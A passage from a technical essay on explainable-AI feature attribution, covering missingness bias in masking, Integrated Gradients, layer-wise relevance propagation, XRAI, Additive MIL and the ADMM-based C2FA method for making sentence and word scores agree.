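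Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured such reactions in image classifiers. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. One model was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They painted its patches black, because such a network slides filters across the image and cannot accept one with holes. The other was ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. It turns each patch into a separate token and can process any number of tokens, so they dropped the tokens of the removed patches.

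When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which make some sense as descriptions of a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, and with a quarter of the image gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible. ViT-S kept most of its original predictions, and its mistakes stayed closer to the original class.

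They then tested what this does to LIME, using 1,000 masked images per explanation. They repeated each explanation with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the patches agreed little more than randomly chosen ones would. They also removed the top-ranked patches to see how fast the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, LIME's explanation for that model did no better than a random explanation or one for a different model, while on ViT-S it clearly did best. This test also blacks out patches, so the bias affects both the test and the explanation.

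Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out reduced the bias and made its explanations distinguishable from random ones. But the retrained network is a different model, so explanations of its predictions may not apply to the original's. Retraining is also not an option for someone who uses a model through a cloud service.

Missingness bias does not always make the levels disagree. Suppose each mask token lowers the output by 0.1, whatever else is in the text. Every word's score is 0.1 too high, and the score of a ten-word sentence is 1 too high. The word scores still add up to the sentence score, although all of them are wrong. The bias causes a contradiction only if the model responds differently to the masks used at the two levels.

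Two findings suggest that this is common. Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias in ResNet-50 when they removed very large patches, so hiding whole regions may bias a model less than hiding many scattered pieces. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that the bias depends strongly on the fraction of features hidden. Sentence masks and word masks hide very different fractions. With two ten-word sentences, half of all sentence masks hide nothing or everything, while 96% of word masks hide six to fourteen of the twenty words.

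Sridhar and colleagues tested a vision transformer on medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on tables of patient data. They counted how often each model predicted each class on intact inputs and on masked ones, and measured the bias from masking as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical. In brain scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy". Some of that shift could be correct, since a mask may hide the tumour. But the shift persisted when they did not mask the central patches, where a tumour was most likely.

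Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model as it is and fits a linear correction to its class scores, preferably a separate one for each fraction of the input hidden. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. MCal could help with two-level explanations because one can apply it before fitting either surrogate. However, it needs the raw class scores, which some cloud services do not provide. A correction based only on the fraction hidden also treats ten scattered words and one ten-word sentence alike. Finally, the correction is trained to reproduce the prediction for the intact input even when the mask hides the decisive evidence, so it might remove some genuine effects along with the bias.

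Built-in support for missing values does not solve the problem either. XGBoost accepts tables with empty cells, but Sridhar and colleagues found that on two of the three tabular datasets, leaving cells empty could make the bias worse than filling them with averages. The success of dropping tokens in ViT-S may therefore not carry over to other kinds of model.

For language models, recent papers disagree about how much harm masking does. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to sentences, arguing that hiding single tokens breaks the syntax and moves the text far from what the model normally processes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, repeat a similar warning from earlier work. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity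 of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims instead that replacing "green" with a mask token in "He is a green hand" removes the word's meaning without such artefacts. None of these passages reports a measurement. Sridhar and colleagues measured a bias in Llama, but they replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS", which may well disturb a model more than a familiar mask token. It is safest to assume that one mask token in a sentence does little harm but that hiding half of the words may do a lot.

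In Yoshikawa and colleagues' text experiment, both levels replace each hidden word with BERT's mask token and differ only in which words they hide. Any missingness bias must therefore come from how different patterns of mask tokens, such as one unbroken row or many scattered ones, affect BERT's output.

With bags of photographs, estimating the HiFAs by removing photographs and the LoFAs by blacking out superpixels treats a missing photograph in two different ways. Yoshikawa and colleagues classify a bag by computing a representation of each photograph with ResNet-50 and adding up the results. A removed photograph adds nothing to this sum, but a photograph with every superpixel blacked out adds whatever ResNet-50 computes for a black image.

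### Telling the causes apart

To test whether hidden content is replaced differently at the two levels, one can hide the same whole twice, once as a unit and once part by part, and compare the model's outputs. If the outputs differ, so do the replacements, and more sampling will not make the scores agree.

Repeating both fits with new random masks, and then with more queries, can reveal sampling error. Sampling error changes from run to run and shrinks as queries accumulate, while a gap due to interaction or missingness bias settles at a fixed size. If the method sums the errors over queries, as Yoshikawa and colleagues' method does, more queries also weaken the penalty's effect, so a gap could shrink because of either lower sampling error or a weaker penalty. Refitting the recorded outputs with a weaker penalty can separate these causes without new queries. Refitting them with a constant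 term also shows whether that term closes the gap.

If a gap remains, one can fit the word surrogate only to masks that keep or hide whole sentences. In the running example, this gives words 1 and 2 a combined score of 1/3 and word 3 a score of 1/3, matching the sentence scores. The contradiction must therefore have come from the four masks that split sentence A. The restricted fit only helps diagnose the contradiction, because it cannot determine how to divide the 1/3 between words 1 and 2.

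It also leaves open whether the model responded to the missing words or to the mask tokens in their place. Changing the replacement, as Jain and colleagues did with their eight colours, can help to answer this, but a change in the scores alone does not prove bias. Replacing a pixel $x_i$ with a value $r_i$ changes the output of a linear model by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight, so the pixel's score depends on $r_i$ even though the model has no special reaction to masking. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that even for linear models the choice of replacement determines which attribution methods score best in a standard test. In a linear model, however, the pixel scores in a region still add up to the region's score for any fixed $r_i$. A change in the gap between a region's score and the sum of its pixel scores is therefore better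 evidence of missingness bias.

No replacement is a neutral reference. Picard and colleagues found that replacements that remove more information tend to produce less natural images, and that the model confidently assigned a class to images made up entirely of the replacement, for most of the replacements they tested. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurring, zeros and random noise in models that answer questions about images, and found that blurring gave the best balance. Jain and colleagues found that blurring reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but didn't remove it, and that people could still roughly recognise objects in fully blurred photographs. A gap that stays the same under several replacements is weak evidence against missingness bias, since the replacements may all distort the model's output in similar ways. The results for ResNet-50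 were much the same when Jain and colleagues replaced black with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour per image or a random colour per pixel.

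## Can the coarse scores simply be sums of the fine ones?

Bottom-up estimation estimates scores only for the words, then adds them up within each sentence to get the sentence's score. The consistency property therefore holds by definition, even if the word scores are random numbers. Yoshikawa and colleagues use this approach, with LIME as the word-level method, as a baseline for their own method.

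The drawback is that the word scores are estimated without regard to sentences. In the three-word text with output $z_1 z_2 z_3$, the word surrogate with a constant term gives each word 1/4. Bottom-up estimation therefore gives 1/2 to sentence A, which has two words, and 1/4 to sentence B, which has one. Hiding either sentence takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two are equally necessary, and A scores twice as high only because it has twice as many words.

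### Scores with a fixed total

The bottom-up route looks most attractive when the fine scores already add up to the model's output. The best-known method with this property is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, which is an uninformative input such as a black image. Moving from the baseline to the input in a straight line, it measures at each point how fast the output $F$ changes with feature $i$, and accumulates these rates:

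$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

By the chain rule, the terms for all the features add up to the rate at which $F$ itself changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral and usually comes within 5% of the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the total and adding points if it is too far off. The method needs the model's gradients, so a customer of a cloud service cannot use it.

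Completeness also holds for groups if each feature belongs to exactly one group, because adding the scores within each group and then adding up the groups counts every feature once. The total is $F(x) - F(x')$ whether the groups are sentences, paragraphs or randomly chosen sets of words. Sundararajan and colleagues use such sums for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%, which leaves 57% for the atoms themselves.

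The fixed total does not show that each group has received the right share. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is zero, and the input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. Changing the baseline can also change the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore ask researchers to report such choices along with the scores.

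Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reaches a fixed total by a different route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and divide it backwards through a neural network, layer by layer. Each neuron's share is its relevance, $R$. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $k$ through a connection of weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

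$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

from neuron $k$. The fractions for each $k$ add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance and the pixel scores add up to the output. This is the conservation rule.

Bach and colleagues warn that scores satisfying conservation need not be unique or meaningful. For a linear model in which two features contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, the formula above returns those contributions as the scores. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute contributions instead gives 1.5 and 0.5. These scores also add up to 2, but the second is positive even though its feature is evidence against the class.

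In real networks, some relevance is also lost. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that biases and the small constants that prevent division by zero absorb part of it, and that layer normalisation and attention break conservation in vision transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that in transformers that add positional embeddings (vectors that encode each token's place) to the input, the word scores miss part of the total unless the relevance of those embeddings is counted too. *HiLRP* (2026) proposes rules meant to preserve conservation across several types of vision transformer. These losses don't affect the consistency property. If the word scores add up to 0.8 for an output of 1, the sentence sums also add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 isn't assigned to any sentence.

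### XRAI

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) built a method for images, *XRAI*, on sums of this kind. They started from the observation that the Integrated Gradients scores of single pixels can be unreliable. They constructed functions of two pixels that equal 1 at one point of a grid and less than 0.5 at every other point, so that both pixels are essential. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, depending on how the function behaved far from that point, but the two scores always summed to 1.

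XRAI works as follows:

1. Segment the image six times, from fine to coarse, so that the segments overlap heavily. Discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels to include their edges.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients for every pixel with both a black and a white baseline. With a black baseline alone, a black pixel always scores zero, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$.
3. Starting from an empty mask, repeatedly add the segment whose new pixels have the highest total score per unit of area.
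4. Stop when the mask covers the image or no segments remain. The order in which segments joined the mask is the ranking of regions.

Dividing by area keeps large segments from ranking highest merely because of their size, but the resulting region scores are densities and no longer add up to the output. Multiplying each density by the number of new pixels recovers scores that do.

To evaluate XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues completely blurred ImageNet photographs, then restored the highest-ranked areas first. They plotted the classifier's accuracy against the amount of information in the partly restored image, estimated from its compressed file size, and computed the area under the curve. On the Inception network, XRAI reached 0.727, against 0.634 for Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines and 0.401 for a random ranking, so grouping the pixels helped considerably. However, Grad-CAM,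 which derives a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, reached 0.724. On ResNet-50, the two methods were just as close in accuracy (0.728 and 0.727), and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead when the curve tracked the predicted probability instead (0.760 against 0.749).

XRAI had a clearer lead in locating objects, with an area under the curve of 0.836 on images with hand-drawn outlines, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM. Segments tend to follow the edges of objects, so part of this advantage probably comes from the segmentation. Both tests assess how well the regions are ranked or placed, but neither compares a region's sum with the effect of removing that region.

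### The effect of removing a region

Completeness fixes the sum of the pixel scores over the whole image, but not over a part of it. Kapishnikov and colleagues justify summing pixel scores over a region with a photograph of a cat and a dog. They argue that if adding the dog to an image of the cat lowers the output for "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, the scores of the dog's pixels must add up to −0.4. But that sum depends on the gradients along a line on which both animals fade in together, so completeness doesn't guarantee that it equals −0.4. The problem doesn't arise in the two-pixel functions because there the two pixels are the entire image.

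A small example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let an image have two patches, each in its own region, and let the output be

$$F = \min(1, z_1 + z_2),$$

so that either patch is enough. With a zero baseline, the line consists of the points $z_1 = z_2 = t$. Each patch has a gradient of 1 until $t = 1/2$, where the output reaches its maximum, and 0 afterwards. Each region therefore scores 1/2. But removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the effect of removing a region is 0. As with the Shapley value, the scores are the same if the output requires both patches ($z_1 z_2$).

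The mismatch between a region's summed score and the effect of removing it does not shrink as regions grow. Suppose a slide has ten tumour patches, any one of which is enough to make the output 1, so that $F = \min(1, z_1 + \dots + z_{10})$. Each patch scores 1/10, and a region with nine of them scores 0.9. Removing that region leaves $F$ at 1, because the tenth patch remains. The sum is a reasonable way to share credit among interchangeable patches, but it badly overstates how much the output would drop without the region.

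LRP adds a further complication, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. A network that computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$ can multiply the first two inputs first or the last two. A recent version of LRP for transformers, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, with an output of 24, the scores are:

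| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computing $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| LRP, computing $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Drop in output after setting to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In each of the first three rows, the scores of the three inputs add up to 24, but the group's score varies from 12 to 18. Two of those group scores belong to networks that always give the same output.

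They also compared word scores with the effect of removing each word, using the language model BERT on two sets of film reviews. On single sentences, the correlation was −0.05 for Integrated Gradients, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.00, 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. These results show that scores with a fixed total are poor predictors of removal effects in an ordinary language model. A low correlation doesn't prove that the scores are bad, because removing one of two interchangeable words has no effect even if the model relies on both.

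A region's sum does equal its removal effect under a condition already familiar from grouped Shapley values. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per region,

$$F(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j),$$

then the Integrated Gradients scores in region $j$ depend only on $g_j$ and add up to $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$. That is exactly the drop in output when the baseline replaces the region.

### Errors in a sum

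Perturbation methods such as LIME add a statistical problem, because they estimate each fine score from a limited number of queries. Suppose a sentence has $D$ words and each word's score has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are uncorrelated, their variances add, so the error in the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{D}$. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and 25 words, the sentence's score has a standard error of 0.1. This is harmless if every word contributes 0.05 and the sentence 1.25, because the relative error is smaller than for a single word. It is serious if one word contributes 0.1 and the other 24 contribute nothing, because the noise from the irrelevant words is about as large as the effect.

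Summing word scores can give a noisier sentence score than estimating it directly. Suppose each mask keeps or hides every feature independently with equal probability, the surrogate has a constant term, and there are many more queries than features. If the word and sentence surrogates both miss the outputs by about $s$, the standard error of each word or sentence score after $N$ queries is roughly $2s/\sqrt{N}$. The sum over $D$ words therefore has an error of about $2s\sqrt{D/N}$. With $s = 0.1$ and 400 queries, a direct sentence score has an error of 0.01, while the sum over a sentence of 20 words has an error of 0.045. The sum would need 8,000 queries to match the direct estimate, 20 times as many, because the sentence has 20 words.

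Errors can also be correlated. If they are all positive, as when each mask token lowers the output a little, they add up in full and the total error grows with $D$ instead of $\sqrt{D}$. If one word's error tends to offset another's, the sum can be more accurate than any of its parts. This explains why Kapishnikov and colleagues found sums over regions more reliable than single pixels. In their two-pixel functions the total is fixed, so an error in one pixel's score comes with an equal and opposite error in the other's.

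The choice of masks can produce the same benefit. In the earlier two-query example, the query without word 3 determined the sum of the scores of words 1 and 2, but not each score separately. Masks that hide whole sentences therefore give precise information about sums of word scores. The ordinary bottom-up route misses this benefit because it draws masks word by word and almost never hides a long sentence completely.

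### Additive MIL

Instead of looking for better scores, one can build a model whose output is a sum. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) did this for pathology slides in *Additive MIL*. A standard attention model turns each patch $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$, multiplies it by an attention weight $a_i$, adds up the results and passes the sum through a small neural network $\psi$. The additive version applies the network to each patch first and adds up afterwards:

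$$\text{standard: } \psi\Bigl(\sum_i a_i h_i\Bigr), \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i \psi(a_i h_i).$$

The term $\psi(a_i h_i)$ contains one positive or negative number per class for each patch. Adding up a class's numbers over all patches gives the model's score for that class before it is converted to a probability. A pathologist can outline any area of tissue and add up the terms of its patches to get that area's exact contribution to the score.

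Javed and colleagues state a theorem that the terms are proportional to the patches' Shapley values. This holds if removing a patch leaves the other attention weights unchanged. But a softmax over the whole bag makes the weights add up to 1, so removing a patch raises the others. Suppose two patches have $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ and equal weights of 1/2, and $\psi$ returns its input. Each patch contributes 1/2. If we remove one and recompute the weights, the other's weight rises to 1 and the output is still 1, as in the example with $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$. If $h_2$ is 0 instead, the contributions are 1/2 and 0, while the Shapley values with recomputed weights are 3/4 and −1/4. The sums in Additive MIL are exact, but a patch's contribution need not equal the effect of removing it. The two would be equal if each weight were computed from its patch alone.

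Javed and colleagues converted three existing models to the additive form and tested each version on three tasks, which were to detect metastases of breast cancer (Camelyon16) and to distinguish subtypes of lung and kidney cancer. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of slides, before and after the change:

| Model | Breast cancer metastases | Lung cancer subtypes | Kidney cancer subtypes |
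|---|---|---|---|
| Average of patches | 0.707 → 0.687 | 0.925 → 0.924 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Attention | 0.750 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.941 | 0.978 → 0.983 |
| TransMIL (a transformer) | 0.775 → 0.844 | 0.932 → 0.934 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

The largest drop is 0.02, and the additive form did better in five of the nine comparisons. Accuracy fell in three, by at most 1.7 percentage points. Javed and colleagues suggest that the constraint limits overfitting, which is plausible for datasets of at most about a thousand slides. But they report no error bars. Camelyon16 has only 129 test slides, so the attention model's gain in accuracy there, from 77.3% to 83.0%, amounts to about seven slides. The results show no measurable harm to performance on these tasks, but they do not establish a benefit.

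Strict additivity must reduce accuracy on some tasks. Suppose a slide is positive if it contains exactly one of two tissue types. A strictly additive model would need to give a positive score to slides with either type alone and a negative score to slides with both or neither. It can't, because the scores for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same number as the scores for the two types alone. The task in the three benchmarks is mainly to detect whether a certain kind of tissue is present, which is easy to express as a sum. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that the limitation might show up on other datasets.

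The additive scores also located tumours somewhat better than attention weights did. On Camelyon16, where cancer often occupies less than 1% of a slide, Javed and colleagues compared both heatmaps from the same model with a pathologist's outlines. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.42 for the additive scores and 0.36 for attention. The signs and classes of the additive scores also helped explain mistakes. The model misclassified one kidney slide because it confused adrenal gland tissue, which was rare in the data, with the subtype it predicted. The attention heatmap highlighted the same tissue but did not reveal the confusion.

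For display, they convert each contribution to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, so a patch with no influence appears as 0.5. Adding these displayed values does not give the score of a larger area, which has to be computed by summing the original contributions. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024), which uses the additive model to locate relevant tissue, describes the same conversion.

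Later work has questioned what the terms refer to more than whether they add up. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) accepts that the decomposition is exact but finds that a heatmap of important regions gives end users limited insight. *SI-MIL* (2023) makes the prediction a linear function of hand-crafted tissue measurements, so its exact sums are over measurements, not locations on the slide. Those measurements rely on a separate network that classifies cell nuclei, so its mistakes carry over to them. According to *GCE-MIL* (2026), attention weights are still used to explain slide-level predictions, although they are trained only for classification.

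Additive MIL also scores only whole patches, the resolution at which the model was trained, so its scores don't distinguish between cells within a patch. To score pixels, one could apply Integrated Gradients to a single patch's term, holding its attention weight fixed. The pixel scores would add up to that patch's contribution minus the term's value for the baseline patch.

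## How does joint estimation make the two levels agree?

C2FA, the joint method of Yoshikawa and colleagues, fits the sentence surrogate and the word surrogate together, under the constraint that each sentence's score (HiFA) equals the sum of its words' scores (LoFAs). Bottom-up estimation also makes the sums match, but it doesn't measure how the model's output changes when a whole sentence is removed. C2FA uses queries that remove whole sentences as well as queries that remove words.

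### The objective

Let $Z_H$ be the matrix whose rows are the $N_H$ sentence masks, $y_H$ the model's outputs for them, and $W_H$ a diagonal matrix of their weights. Define $Z_L$, $W_L$ and $y_L$ in the same way for the $N_L$ word masks, and let $\beta$ stand for the vector of all the LoFAs. The weighted squared errors of the two surrogates are

$$L_H(\alpha) = \tfrac12 (y_H - Z_H\alpha)^\top W_H (y_H - Z_H\alpha), \qquad L_L(\beta) = \tfrac12 (y_L - Z_L\beta)^\top W_L (y_L - Z_L\beta).$$

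C2FA solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\; L_H(\alpha) + L_L(\beta) + \lambda_H \Omega_H(\alpha) + \lambda_L \Omega_L(\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha = M\beta.$$

The functions $\Omega_H$ and $\Omega_L$ penalise large scores, and $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_L$ set how strongly. In the experiments, both penalties are sums of squares. Without the constraint, the problem splits into two separate LIME fits, so only the constraint lets sentence queries influence word scores and word queries influence sentence scores.

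### The alternating updates

Yoshikawa and colleagues solve this problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), for which they rely on Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011), *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*. ADMM breaks a constrained problem into small steps, each of which changes one group of variables and leaves the rest alone. C2FA first makes a copy of each set of scores, $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$, and moves the penalties onto the copies. There are now three conditions to satisfy: $\alpha = \bar\alpha$, $\beta = \bar\beta$ and $\alpha = M\beta$. Each has a vector of multipliers ($v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$), which accumulate the violations from one pass to the next, and a squared term that discourages violations directly. The function to minimise becomes

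$$\begin{aligned} &L_H(\alpha) + L_L(\beta) + \lambda_H\Omega_H(\bar\alpha) + \lambda_L\Omega_L(\bar\beta) \\ &+ v_1^\top(\alpha-\bar\alpha) + v_2^\top(\beta-\bar\beta) + v_3^\top(\alpha - M\beta) \\ &+ \tfrac{\mu_1}{2}\bigl(\|\alpha-\bar\alpha\|^2 + \|\beta-\bar\beta\|^2\bigr) + \tfrac{\mu_2}{2}\|\alpha - M\beta\|^2 . \end{aligned}$$

All the variables start at zero. One pass of the algorithm then does the following:

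1. Update the sentence scores $\alpha$.
2. Update their copy, $\bar\alpha = (v_1 + \mu_1\alpha)/(\mu_1 + 2\lambda_H)$. The penalty acts here, by shrinking the copy.
3. Update the word scores $\beta$, using the new $\alpha$.
4. Update their copy, $\bar\beta = (v_2 + \mu_1\beta)/(\mu_1 + 2\lambda_L)$.
5. Add $\mu_1(\alpha-\bar\alpha)$ to $v_1$, $\mu_1(\beta-\bar\beta)$ to $v_2$ and $\mu_2(\alpha - M\beta)$ to $v_3$.

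To derive the update for $\alpha$, collect the terms that contain it and set their gradient to zero:

$$Z_H^\top W_H(Z_H\alpha - y_H) + v_1 + v_3 + \mu_1(\alpha - \bar\alpha) + \mu_2(\alpha - M\beta) = 0.$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \bigl(Z_H^\top W_H Z_H + (\mu_1+\mu_2)I\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(Z_H^\top W_H y_H + \mu_1\bar\alpha + \mu_2 M\beta - v_1 - v_3\bigr).$$

The algorithm that Yoshikawa and colleagues print has $-\mu_1\bar\alpha$ instead of $+\mu_1\bar\alpha$. This is probably a misprint, because their update for $\beta$ has the corresponding term with a plus sign:

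$$\beta = \bigl(Z_L^\top W_L Z_L + \mu_1 I + \mu_2 M^\top M\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(Z_L^\top W_L y_L + \mu_1\bar\beta + \mu_2 M^\top\alpha + M^\top v_3 - v_2\bigr).$$

The printed line still produces scores that add up, so the mistake is easy to miss. If the iterations converge with the minus sign, they give the solution for a sentence penalty of $\lambda_H + \mu_1$ instead of $\lambda_H$. With the published settings ($\mu_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_H$ either 0.1 or 1), that penalty would be 0.2 or 1.1.

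The three-word text shows how the multipliers work when every mask at both levels is used with equal weights, no penalties, and $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0.1$. On the first pass, each sentence scores 0.313, while the word scores sum to 0.246 in sentence A and 0.128 in sentence B. The gaps are 0.067 and 0.184, so $v_3$ becomes (0.007, 0.018). In later passes, a positive multiplier lowers the sentence's score and raises the scores of its words, and it grows until the gap closes. At this rate, $v_3$ takes dozens of passes to reach its solution, (0.24, 0.33). With $\mu_2 = 0.001$, the smallest value Yoshikawa and colleagues try, it takes more than 1,500.

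The algorithm stops when the squared change in the copies since the last pass and the sum of the squared violations of all three conditions are both below $10^{-4}$. Both tests are necessary because a small $\mu_2$ can make the changes tiny while the gap between the levels is still wide. When the algorithm stops, each $\alpha_j$ is within 0.01 of the sum of its $\beta_{jd}$. A difference of 0.01 is negligible for a cat photograph with a score of 0.89, but not for C2FA's sentence scores in one example review from Yoshikawa and colleagues, which are of the order of 0.02.

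The algorithm also returns the copies $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ rather than $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and small differences between $\beta$ and $\bar\beta$ can add up within a sentence. For a sentence of 20 words, the returned scores could differ from the required sum by up to $0.01\sqrt{22}$, or about 0.047. Returning $\bar\beta$ and $M\bar\beta$ would make the sums exact with no drawback.

If ADMM runs to convergence with the correct sign, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ affect only the number of passes, not the scores. Yoshikawa and colleagues nevertheless choose $\mu_2$ on validation data, as they do the penalties. If that choice changed the scores, the iterations must have stopped before converging.

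### Cost and convergence

The queries take $(N_H + N_L)Q$ operations, where $Q$ is the number needed to run the model once. The algorithm then inverts one $J \times J$ matrix and one $D^\dagger \times D^\dagger$ matrix, which takes on the order of $J^3 + D^{\dagger 3}$ operations, and reuses the inverses in every pass. Yoshikawa and colleagues count on the order of $T(J^2D^\dagger + JD^{\dagger 2})$ operations for $T$ passes. Multiplying the matrices only by vectors reduces this to $TD^{\dagger 2}$. For a text of 200 words, the larger inversion takes about 8 million operations and each pass about 40,000, while a single run of BERT takes billions. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that the total time grew in proportion to the number of word queries, as it does for separate estimation.

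The standard guarantee that ADMM converges does not cover C2FA, because it applies to two groups of variables updated in turn and C2FA has four. Tao and Yuan (2016) note in *Convergence analysis of the direct extension of ADMM for multiple-block separable convex minimization* that the guarantee fails for three or more groups. They prove convergence for $m$ groups if $m-2$ of the functions are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. The two squared penalties in C2FA supply the two strongly convex functions needed for four groups.

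But strong convexity alone does not guarantee that three-group ADMM converges. *A Convergent 3-Block Semi-Proximal ADMM* (Li, Sun and Toh, 2014) discusses an example by Chen, He, Ye and Yuan in which the function to minimise is $(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2)/20$. All three terms are strongly convex, yet the algorithm diverges when the penalty parameter is 1. Any theorem that requires only one of the three functions to be strongly convex must therefore also restrict that parameter. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, the last group needs no extra stabilising term if the parameter is small enough. The title of *AI-Assisted Discovery and Construction of a Counterexample to the Convergence of Three-Block ADMM* (2026) refers to another divergent case, which has a particularly simple constraint.

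Updating the variables in a different order removes the doubt about convergence. One condition links the scores $\alpha$ to $\bar\alpha$, another links $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and a third links $\beta$ to $\bar\beta$. No condition links $\alpha$ to $\bar\beta$ or $\bar\alpha$ to $\beta$, so one can update $\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ together, then $\bar\alpha$ and $\beta$ together, then the multipliers. This is ordinary two-group ADMM, so the standard convergence guarantee applies.

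### One regression on the parts

There is also a way to do without the iterations. Since $\alpha = M\beta$, the sentence scores are not free variables, and we can replace them wherever they occur. The sentence surrogate's prediction for a mask $z^H$ becomes

$$\alpha^\top z^H = (M\beta)^\top z^H = \beta^\top (M^\top z^H).$$

The vector $M^\top z^H$ is the word mask that hides every word of each hidden sentence. A sentence query is thus one more row in the word-level regression, and the whole problem is

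$$\min_\beta\; L_H(M\beta) + L_L(\beta) + \lambda_H\Omega_H(M\beta) + \lambda_L\Omega_L(\beta).$$

With sums of squares as penalties, setting the gradient to zero gives the solution directly:

$$\beta = \bigl(M^\top Z_H^\top W_H Z_H M + Z_L^\top W_L Z_L + 2\lambda_H M^\top M + 2\lambda_L I\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(M^\top Z_H^\top W_H y_H + Z_L^\top W_L y_L\bigr).$$

Once $\beta$ is known, $\alpha = M\beta$. The formula for $\beta$ requires solving one system of $D^\dagger$ equations, which is about as much work as C2FA does before its first pass, and it leaves no gap between the levels. ADMM is therefore unnecessary for the version of C2FA in the experiments. ADMM is more useful with other penalties or constraints, such as a Lasso penalty on both sets of scores or a requirement that scores not be negative. Yoshikawa and colleagues list the ability to add these as an advantage of the method.

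In this form, C2FA is close to bottom-up LIME. Adding the sentence masks to the word masks, fitting a single LIME regression and summing the word scores gives the same result, apart from the penalty on the sums. Yoshikawa and colleagues leave inputs with three or more levels to future work, but this form already extends to them, because a query that hides a paragraph is also a word mask and only adds a row to the regression.

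For the running example, we minimise the squared error over the four sentence masks and the eight word masks, with equal weights and no penalty. The equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 & 3 \\ 4 & 6 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\beta_{11}\\ \beta_{12}\\ \beta_{21}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

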